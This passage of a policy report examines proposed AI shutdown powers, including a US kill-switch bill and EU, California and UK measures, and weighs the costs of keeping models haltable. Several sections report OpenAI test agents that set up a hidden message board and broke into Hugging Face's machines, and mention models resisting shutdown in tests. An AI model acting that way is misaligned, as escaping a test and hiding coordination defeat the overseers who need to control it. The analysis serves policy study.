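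The bill dealt with outside copies mainly by requiring the developer, before release, to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or enable mass casualties or similar harm. Anyone who spent over $10 million fine-tuning the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations became the developer of a new model and had to be able to shut it down. Versions fine-tuned below either threshold still counted as derivatives of the original, so no developer had to be able to stop them once they were on other people's machines. However, companies renting out large computing clusters had to be able to shut down the machines rented by any customer with enough computing power to train a covered model.

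Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would go further than SB 1047 by letting a federal official order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It applies to a company that meets three conditions:

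- It operates an AI system whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at cloud prices.
- It offers that technology to others through an API, a hosted service or a similar mechanism.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, end all users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill doesn't define how shutting a system down differs from stopping its inference.

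The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its functions, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls these measures a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which is much like the scheme that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023. But the department would only have to consider them, so the final rules could leave them out. The bill doesn't require companies to test their switches or to complete a shutdown within a set time. A company could therefore comply without having a halt capability in the full sense.

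Once the department determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, it can order the company to take proportionate action, up to a shutdown. The company must preserve the weights and usage records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The department must verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means. Preserving the weights lets investigators study the model and allows a mistaken order to be reversed, but it also leaves a copy that somebody could restart or steal.

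The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the department doesn't reply within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't bar the court from suspending the order while considering the case.

The department can fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, but only after notice and a hearing. It can also ask the attorney general to go to court. For a company that only just meets the revenue condition, $20 million is about 15 times its average daily revenue from the technology. For one earning $50 billion a year, it is about 15 percent, so a very large company could afford to resist for a while.

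The bill's prospects are uncertain. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted shutdown powers passed before the new Congress begins in January.

### Which deployments the Act reaches

This table assumes that the developer meets all three conditions.

| Where the model runs | Does the Act reach it? |
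|---|---|
| The developer's hosted service | Yes |
| A partner's cloud | Yes, and the cloud company may have its own duty |
| A fine-tuned version on the provider's machines | Probably |
| Only inside the developer's company | Unclear |
| A customer's private or classified network | Unclear |
| Another company's student model | Only if the student and its maker meet the conditions too |
| A commercial host of published weights | Apparently, if the host meets the conditions |
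| Users' own machines, from published weights | Not according to Lieu |

The unclear cases depend on what "such technology" means in the revenue condition. If it means a single model, the Act would not have covered Fable 5 when Anthropic released it in June 2026, because the model had earned nothing in 2025. Lawmakers can hardly have intended to exempt every model in its first year, so the phrase probably covers all of a company's expensive systems together. That would mean a company earning enough from them must be able to stop each one.

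If its training cost enough, this broader reading would include OpenAI's internal research model, which ran most of the agents in the July break-in. It would also include copies of Claude on classified networks, which Anthropic told the courts it could not switch off. To comply, Anthropic would need a lease on those copies or an exemption.

Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change them however they want after release, though he did not rule out including them in an alert system later. The bill contains no explicit exemption for them. A company that only publishes weights falls outside the bill because it doesn't offer the model as a service. But a company that published a model and also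 earned $500 million from hosting it could face a duty to stop copies it cannot reach, unless the rules limit the duty to machines it controls.

The department could settle this itself, because the bill tells it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, taking into account how developers make weights available. It could exempt open-weight models or bring more of them in. The annual updates could also keep the $100 million threshold from covering fewer models as it gets cheaper to train a model of a given ability.

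#### When a test escapes

The Act excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its definition of a covered incident. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its flaws. Without this exclusion, a company could trigger an emergency order just by finding in a laboratory test that its model resists shutdown.

But OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company could argue that everything they did was part of structured testing. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's production machines were not part of one. The government has the better argument about red-teaming, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so it's unclear whether that must also take place in a controlled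 environment.

Lieu has repeatedly cited escaped agents as a reason to pass the bill, so he presumably wants it to cover them. The published draft is time-stamped July 13, a week before OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, so its drafters probably didn't have such a case in mind.

The ambiguity matters most for reporting. If the department issued an order, the company would have to obey while it argued about the definition. But the department first has to learn of the incident, and a company that considers it part of a test may never report it.

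Even when an incident is reportable, companies would have 15 days to report it, which could be too late. If OpenAI's discovery of its agents' message board on June 27 had counted as a covered incident, the report would have been due on July 12, a day after the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face. Under the 48-hour deadline that California's advisers have proposed, it would have been due 12 days before the leak. Congress could fix the definition so that the exclusion no longer applies once a system affects a machine or person outside the test.

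### Europe, California and the other bills

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who could give the order | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | European Commission | General-purpose models on the EU market, including open-weight ones |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | US Secretary of Homeland Security | Mainly large hosted models |
| California's recommendations | Not yet a bill | State officials | Dangerous systems whose developers refuse to contain them |
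| UK amendments | Opposed by the government | A government minister | AI systems and data centers in Britain |

The EU AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Under the law's timetable, it could enforce these rules from August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the American bill, the Act covers both downloadable models and those offered through an API. But a recall order can't remove other people's copies of published weights, and withdrawing a hosted model from the EU market doesn't halt it, since the developer can keep running it for customers elsewhere.

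California is again considering an emergency shutoff for the most advanced AI models, an idea Governor Newsom previously vetoed. He issued an executive order on September 18 that called for recommendations, and he named four experts to advise on them. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the shutoff among the options.

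Newsom released the recommendations on November 18. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story published by Lost Coast Outpost, reports that state officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Large developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. This is better than the federal bill's requirement to maintain that capability, because a demonstration can expose a forgotten copy or a switch that doesn't work. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "real shutdown authority", and legislators can start introducing bills on December 7.

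Congress could block that effort. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Feldgoise and colleagues list two more kill-switch proposals, Senate bill S. 5417 and a House bill from Representative Kean. Neither California's proposal nor the federal ones had become law as of November 23, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

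### Britain's case against a national switch

British lawmakers proposed two shutdown powers as amendments to a cybersecurity bill. In the House of Commons, Alex Sobel's amendment would let a minister turn off data centers or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly reports that 11 MPs supported it. ControlAI, a campaign group that helped Sobel write the amendment, describes the power as a last resort in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. In the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, which he called a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

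The UK government rejected the idea of an AI kill switch on September 11. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office's statement that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes both the spokesperson and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who made a similar argument about superintelligent systems built in the United States.

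The government is right about attacks from abroad. If agents on American machines attacked a British hospital, switching off British data centers would not stop them. But a national off switch could help if the dangerous system were running in Britain, or if British hospitals were relying on a model that had started giving wrong doses. Blocking that model in Britain would protect their patients even if it kept running elsewhere.

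The argument is also much weaker for the United States, where many leading developers are based. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* notes that the June export-control order cut off British users without warning. The US government could therefore cut off British access to an American model, but the British government had no comparable power to stop one running in the United States.

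Britain has instead focused on oversight and planning for incidents. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament in October that the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. A few days later the government proposed its own amendment to the cybersecurity bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the amendment would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and penalize companies that refuse. It could cover developers of open-weight models if an energy company or data center relied on their models. These powers could help officials find a problem early, but a foreign company might leave the British market in response.

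Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds has warned that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to a December 7 report by Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Smith cites research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. These figures suggest that regulation has some effect, although companies can delay a release for other reasons.

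Prime Minister Andy Burnham is seeking an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's G20 presidency next year. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims, including that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. An agreement among the countries that host most of the machines would answer the government's objection to a national switch. But negotiating one could take years, and until then Britain would lack a power to stop a dangerous system within its borders.

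### Who decides, and on what evidence

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article in the legal publication *Lawfare*, that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who gives a shutdown order, what the order shuts off, and when it is justified.

The AI Kill Switch Act clearly specifies who may order a halt, but it defines a covered incident much more loosely. Some incidents count only if they kill at least 10 people or cause $100 million in damage. A "loss-of-control scenario", however, requires no minimum harm and includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that deleted a customer's files to finish a task sooner might qualify. The bill requires a proportionate response, which should rule out shutting down a whole model over a few lost files. But it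 doesn't set a standard of evidence or require the department to show its evidence to the company.

Past damage is also a poor guide to whether a halt is worthwhile, because a halt can't undo it. Officials should compare the cost of a halt with the further harm it would prevent. If a company earns $20 billion a year from a model, a week's halt costs it about $380 million in revenue, nearly four times the damage needed for an incident to qualify.

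The Act may also be too narrow for some emergencies, because the department can issue an order only after an incident. It probably would not have authorized the June order against Fable 5, since the jailbreak that prompted that order had caused no reported harm. To act earlier, a government would still have to rely on export controls or another law.

A valid order would not guarantee a quick stop either. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a rogue system's power quickly today. If a company refused to act, the realistic route would be the courts. They criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide and too little on how to carry out the decision. That criticism fits the Act fairly well, since the department can use fines and lawsuits but cannot operate the switch itself.

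#### The danger of political misuse

A shutdown power also gives officials a way to punish a company they dislike. They may not need to use it, since a company that could lose its main product overnight might give in to unrelated demands.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic came three months after the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk. The timing doesn't show that the order was retaliation, since the jailbreak was real, but the government offered so little evidence at the time that outsiders could not easily tell whether its reasons were security or politics.

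Supporters can reply that a dedicated law is safer than an improvised one. MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, presents the bill as a way to keep humans in control. The bill requires consultation with two other officials and a report to Congress, and it provides a route to court. If it had governed the June dispute, Anthropic could have expected an answer to its appeal by June 19, 11 days before the controls ended.

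The bill would not prevent a president from using export controls instead. It would also exempt any nonpublic information in companies' submissions from public-records laws. This would protect trade secrets and details of security flaws, but it could make a politically motivated order harder to expose. An order would have no expiry date, so a company that lost its appeal would have to wait for officials to change their minds.

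Congress could let an order to halt a model take effect at once but lapse after seven days unless a judge had seen the evidence, in private if necessary, and extended it. Officials could still act within minutes, but they could not keep a model off for months on their own authority. A judge might wrongly let a dangerous model return, so the law should allow officials to seek a new order if they find new evidence.

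Public pressure makes such limits more important. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. After a frightening incident, few officials would want to be responsible for leaving a model running.

### Could the rules encourage models nobody can stop?

If the law covers only hosted models, developers could avoid it by publishing their weights, but companies large enough to fall under the AI Kill Switch Act are unlikely to do this. They earn at least $500 million a year from their models, and publishing the weights would let competitors sell the same service. Complying should cost them much less than losing those sales, because they can already switch off most of what they host. They might be more tempted to supply customers with private copies if the department decided that the duty didn't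 cover those copies.

Customers have a stronger reason to change. Suppose a business expects to lose its hosted model for 18 days once every three years, or about 1.6 percent of the time, and a downloaded model does the same work 5 percent less well. Switching permanently to the downloaded model would cause a larger loss than the suspensions do. Keeping it in reserve for use during suspensions would reduce the average loss from 1.6 percent to about 0.1 percent, plus the cost of maintaining it.

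Many businesses might therefore stay with hosted models and keep an open one ready as a backup. That would be sensible for each of them, and it would make officials more willing to order a halt because less would break. Once a halt began, though, much of their use would move to models nobody can recall. That shift is harmless if the hosted model had a fault that the open one lacks, but the halt would achieve much less if officials were worried about an ability that both models have.

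Governments may respond more strongly than businesses. ITPro's article argues that British companies should rely less on foreign technology, and the June order gave them a good reason to. A country that fears losing access to American models can pay for its own or download Chinese ones. Either option makes the country more resilient and leaves fewer of the models it uses subject to an American order.

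Little direct evidence exists for any of these effects, because no American law like this is in force yet. They are also a weak argument for exempting hosted models. The most capable models are usually available only as hosted services for their first few months, when a switch can reach most copies. Lawmakers can narrow the gap by extending the duty to smaller commercial hosts of open-weight models. To cover copies on private machines, a law has to apply before the developer publishes the weights, as SB 1047 would have.

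## What keeping a halt capability costs

Keeping a model where somebody can stop it places an ongoing burden, mostly on users and rival developers, even if nobody ever orders a halt. A halt adds further burdens, which also fall on the provider, and the provider usually makes the decision. A provider may therefore be happy to have the ability to stop a model but reluctant to use it.

### The price of closed models

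The best evidence on standing costs is about price. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models and handles just under 1 percent of the market. From May to September 2025, closed models processed about 80 percent of the tokens and earned about 96 percent of the revenue. That summer they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. Open models scored about 90 percent as high as closed models on a test of PhD-level science questions.

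Nagle and Yue then estimated how much users could have saved:

1. For each week from June to August, they checked whether each closed model had an open rival that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark.
2. If it did, they moved all of the closed model's use to that rival.
3. They recalculated the bill. Spending fell by about 71 percent in the middle estimate.
4. They applied that percentage to a market of $35.1 billion for 2025, which gave a saving of $24.8 billion.

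Other assumptions gave savings from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. All of these figures leave out the cost of switching. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* that Nagle considers this cost a valid reason to stay with a closed model. The figures also depend on benchmark scores being a full measure of quality, when customers may be paying for reliability or a supplier they trust. Finally, they depend on OpenRouter's users being typical. Nagle and Yue think those users are unusually willing to try open models, which would make the estimate too low.

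The price gap between open and closed models is better read as an upper limit on what users pay for the ability to halt a model. Open models are cheap largely because many hosts compete to run them. DeepSeek-V3 was available from 16 hosts, but GPT-5 was available only from OpenAI and Microsoft. A developer could let more hosts compete to sell a closed model and require each of them to stop it on request, although the developer would then have more copies to track.

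Nagle and Yue also calculate the reverse, which is more relevant to a halt. If open models did not exist, their users would have to spend an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion a year on the cheapest closed models that were at least as good. That is roughly the direct cost of having only models that somebody could halt. The estimate is probably too low, because closed developers could raise their prices if they didn't have to compete with open models.

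Open models have also become much more popular since then. In August 2026, they processed 56 percent of the tokens on another routing service, Vercel's AI Gateway (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). The discount is smaller for the best models, however. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index in September, at 60 percent of the price. Losing open models would therefore affect far more use today, though users of the best ones would lose a smaller discount.

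Routing services attract customers who like to switch models. But among large businesses, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reported that open-weight models were still "far from the norm" in August. Running a model in-house takes work that a hosted service would otherwise do. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27 percent named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models, 26 percent security, privacy or compliance, and 24 percent maintenance. Only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough.

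### Thirty days of customer data

A provider can switch off a model without storing any customer data, but it may need that data to know when to act and against whom. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. It wanted to investigate jailbreaks and catch misuse spread across many sessions and accounts, which checking requests one at a time would miss. Anthropic acknowledged that month that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

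Many of those costs fell on regulated businesses. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that lets another firm hold its data may have to notify its customers and change its contracts with them. Some companies must also follow strict rules about who may read legal files or drug-safety reports.

In September Anthropic announced an alternative designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still scan it, but send warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

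*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) presented this as a retreat after complaints. The Stack pointed out that customers still have to store the data, so Anthropic mainly changed who holds it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page still lists 30-day retention as the default for Fable 5.2, released in November. Eligible customers can use the model with no retention until the new system is ready.

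The new system should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's password, because the bank also wants to stop the thief. It is weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning goes to that customer. If a customer's requests aren't retained at all, Anthropic can't look back through them when it learns of a new jailbreak.

Data retention can also make a stop much less disruptive. A provider that traces an attack to five accounts can block those accounts without interrupting anyone else's service. A business that downloads a model avoids the privacy problem because its data never leaves its own machines, but nobody outside the business can look for misuse.

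### Independence, customization and research

A country that relies on hosted models depends on the companies and governments that control them, as British users learned from the June order. Mozilla describes several groups that have built or used models of their own instead. A New Zealand broadcaster is making speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium has released a national model along with its data and training code.

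A country that trains a model and keeps the weights on its own machines is independent and can still stop the model. But most countries can't afford to train a leading model, so they have to rent a foreign one or download one. Nagle expects poorer countries to depend on open models, and he warns that the United States could lose influence if those models all come from China.

Customization is another reason to want the weights. Hosted customers can make only the changes their provider allows, and OpenAI is ending self-service fine-tuning in January. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, attributes much of the enthusiasm for open models to the control they give users over their data, the model's behavior and their exposure to a supplier that changes its terms. He works for a software vendor, but Kulp heard a similar concern from a potential customer, an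 executive at the software company SmartBear who did not want to risk an AI lab launching a product that competed with his own.

For researchers, the main loss is the ability to repeat experiments. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that in February OpenAI removed the regularly updated version of GPT-4o from its API and has not offered a fixed copy of the model's later form. Outsiders therefore can't run new tests on the model whose loss many users had protested. Published weights let researchers keep running a model, but none of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined came with the full information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, so researchers can't fully reproduce those models.

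| Standing cost | Users | Rival developers and hosts | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Pay more when few companies sell the model | Can't compete to run it | Earns more, but pays for monitoring and spare capacity |
| Privacy | Must let someone scan their data, and may pay to store it | Little effect | Loses customers who refuse |
| Independence | Can lose access through a foreign decision | Can't build a local version | Loses cautious governments |
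| Customization | Get only the changes on offer | Can't adapt or merge the model | Has to run and police a fine-tuning service |
| Research | Get fewer independent safety checks | Can't study the weights | Misses flaws that outsiders would find |

These costs rarely give a developer a reason to abandon control. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated in *Competing for the Future of AI*, using Hugging Face data, that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to the developer. Developers who publish weights do so mainly for longer-term reasons. For other developers, keeping the weights private preserves the ability to halt the model and is also more profitable, at least at first.

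### What outages show about a halt

An outage is the closest thing to an unplanned halt. These four outages affected AI services or showed how quickly a fault at one supplier can spread.

| Outage | Cause | Duration | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty update to security software | Withdrawn after 78 minutes, but some companies took days to recover | About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights |
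| ChatGPT, June 2025 | A routine update that cut many servers off from the network | More than 10 hours | Many requests failed in the app and the API |
| Amazon's cloud, October 2025 | A fault in the system that directs traffic to a database service | About 15 hours | Failures at Snapchat, Signal, several British banks and the AI search service Perplexity |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | An oversized configuration file | Nearly 6 hours, with the worst over in about 3 | Many websites failed to load, including X, ChatGPT and Claude |

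In the CrowdStrike case, reversing the mistake took much less time than repairing its effects. The same could happen after a mistaken halt if customers' systems fail badly when a model becomes unavailable.

Outages probably understate the cost of a long halt, because customers can postpone work for a few hours but not for weeks. A service that promises 99.9 percent availability can be down for about 8.8 hours a year. The 18-day Claude shutdown lasted about 49 times that long. A company that planned only to wait would have coped with any of the AI outages in the table, but not with that shutdown.

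### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The best-studied case of users losing a model is OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It shows how users can put pressure on a provider, although it wasn't a halt, because the model kept running for API customers.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been the default model for 451 days, with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users at once. Paying customers complained so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a second withdrawal, which took effect on February 13 and has lasted. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models offered more control over their tone, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the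 model only for paying users.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days. About 13 percent described depending on the model for work, and about 27 percent described an emotional attachment to it. One person who used it as a creative partner called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business", while others mourned a friend. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28 percent demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

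Wu examined 61,846 posts in 38 languages through March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or a continuing relationship, and 28 percent said nothing else was equivalent. Only about 2 percent of all classifiable posts were mainly about finding an alternative. This suggests that listing replacement models would not have satisfied most of the people posting.

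Both studies sampled people who cared enough to use a protest hashtag. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and the users in Wu's sample averaged about ten posts each. The studies therefore show why committed users objected, but not how many users suffered or how badly.

OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, yet it kept offering GPT-4o for another six months. It might have withdrawn the model despite users' objections if the danger had been more serious. But the users most affected by emotional reliance may also fight hardest to keep the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that this kind of attachment is itself a safety concern.

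The second withdrawal may have lasted because of the two weeks' notice, the improved replacements or the smaller number of remaining users. OpenAI changed all three, so the case can't show which mattered most.

### Why a costly switch is less credible

O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence to get worse as more people use a model and use it for more sensitive work. A provider that withdraws a model risks damaging its reputation, losing revenue and being sued over broken contracts. Customers may move to a less cautious competitor and never return. Michael Vermeer of RAND made a similar point to Hall, citing the harm a shutdown does to competitiveness and operations. These are expert judgments, not measurements, but OpenAI's reversal over GPT-4o fits them.

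Suppose a provider suspects that its model is about to cause $10 billion of damage, and a halt would prevent all of it. The provider would bear $1 billion of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business. A halt would cost the provider $200 million and its customers $300 million. For everyone combined, a halt is worthwhile if the suspicion has more than a 5 percent chance of being right (500 ÷ 10,000). A provider that counts only its own losses would wait until the chance passed 20 percent (200 ÷ 1,000).

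| Change | Provider halts above | Best for everyone above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% |
| Good fallbacks halve the cost of a halt for everyone | 10% | 2.5% |
| The provider bears 40% of the damage | 5% | 5% |
| Contracts shift $150 million of the provider's cost to customers | 5% | 5% |
| Contracts shift $180 million to customers | 2% | 5% |

Fallbacks make both the provider and its customers better off, but they don't close the gap by themselves. Liability for damage can close it, and so can contracts that excuse the provider from paying for a halt. But if the contracts excuse too much, the provider will stop the model too readily, at its customers' expense.

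### One switch as a single point of failure

NVIDIA objects to kill switches in chips on the grounds that they create a single point of failure. The same objection applies when a single provider can halt a model with one switch. The more people depend on that provider, the more damage a mistaken, malicious or unjustified halt would do. Safeguards on the switch only partly answer the objection, because safeguards that prevent mistakes can also delay a necessary halt.

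Using several providers is a better answer. A business could then lose one model without losing AI altogether, and each provider could still stop its own model. Many businesses already have some of this protection. Falconer cites a survey in which 37 percent of enterprises were running five or more models.

The protection depends on whether the providers fail independently. Suppose two services are each unavailable 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, they will be down together for only about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from failures at a shared supplier, the overlap rises to more than four hours. ChatGPT and Claude belong to competing companies, but the Cloudflare outage affected both.

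### Fallbacks that fail for the same reason

The right fallback depends on why the first model stopped.

| Reason for the halt | Fallback that may share the problem | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden fault in the weights | An earlier version, or another model from the same base | A model with a different base |
| A dangerous ability | Any model with similar abilities | A less capable model |
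| A failed cloud or network supplier | Any model that relies on that supplier | A model that reaches users by another route |
| An order against the developer | The developer's other models | Another developer's model |
| An agent following a harmful plan | Any model that receives the agent's notes and passwords | Human staff, until someone has reviewed the task |

A model bought from another company may still share the first model's faults. The second company may have distilled its model from the first company's, or may run it on the same cloud. A customer should ask about both possibilities before relying on the second model.

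A fallback also needs enough capacity. If a provider with 40 percent of the market halts its only model and all its customers switch to other providers at once, those providers have to handle 67 percent more traffic. A customer's plan might therefore work when tested alone but fail during a real halt. Hospitals and emergency services could reserve capacity in advance, while other customers could plan for reduced service or longer waits.

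Businesses can test a fallback model cheaply by sending it a small share of ordinary work, perhaps 2 percent. They would soon notice if an update had broken their prompts or the answers had worsened. If the fallback costs about as much to use as the main model, most of the expense is staff time.

### Other ways to make a halt cheaper

**Advance notice.** A provider can give weeks of notice before a retirement but perhaps none before an emergency halt. It can still announce in advance what would trigger a halt, how it will contact customers and which services it will restore first. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contacting safety-critical customers before others. For planned retirements, OpenAI lets organizations keep some older models for a limited transition, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

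Limiting how often people can use a model, or which tools it can reach, costs less than withdrawing it. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company lowers an hourly limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In another, the company allows no exceptions, because attackers could break into the approved accounts and continue from there. Exceptions therefore make sense when the danger comes from ordinary users or heavy use, but not when attackers can take over the exempt accounts.

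**Portable prompts and data.** Customers can switch services more easily if they can export their conversations, instructions and test cases in a form that other services accept. Lai proposes archives and ways to carry parts of a relationship from one model to another. But a prompt tuned to one model may work badly on the next, and some GPT-4o users insisted that their companion could not exist on any other model. Portability probably helps businesses more than it helps people attached to a particular model.

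**Rehearsals.** Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies have "no prayer" of making a kill switch work. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) also urges businesses to plan for a shutdown. A rehearsal can expose problems on the customer's side, such as a program that crashes when the model doesn't answer. Netflix has long tested its systems similarly, by shutting down its own servers at random during working hours.

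Four one-hour rehearsals a year would take a model offline for about 0.05 percent of the time. The provider could start with one region and with customers who volunteer, and exclude hospitals until their fallbacks had worked in private tests. Regular rehearsals would also discourage customers from building products that can't work without the model, and so slow the growth of the dependence that O'Brien and colleagues worry about.

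A provider that has promised constant service may feel pressure to restart a model before it is safe. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that exempt emergencies from that promise and set refunds in advance. Contracts can also require customers in critical fields to keep a fallback. These terms settle who pays for an outage, but they can't protect patients if a hospital ignores the fallback requirement.

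Providers could also share the cost of halts through a mutual fund, as shipowners do for large losses. O'Brien and colleagues caution that such a fund would need rules to stop members from abusing it. For example, it could pay only when an independent reviewer agreed that the provider had good reason to halt, whether or not the danger proved real. If the fund didn't cover false alarms, a provider would still have a reason to wait until it was certain.
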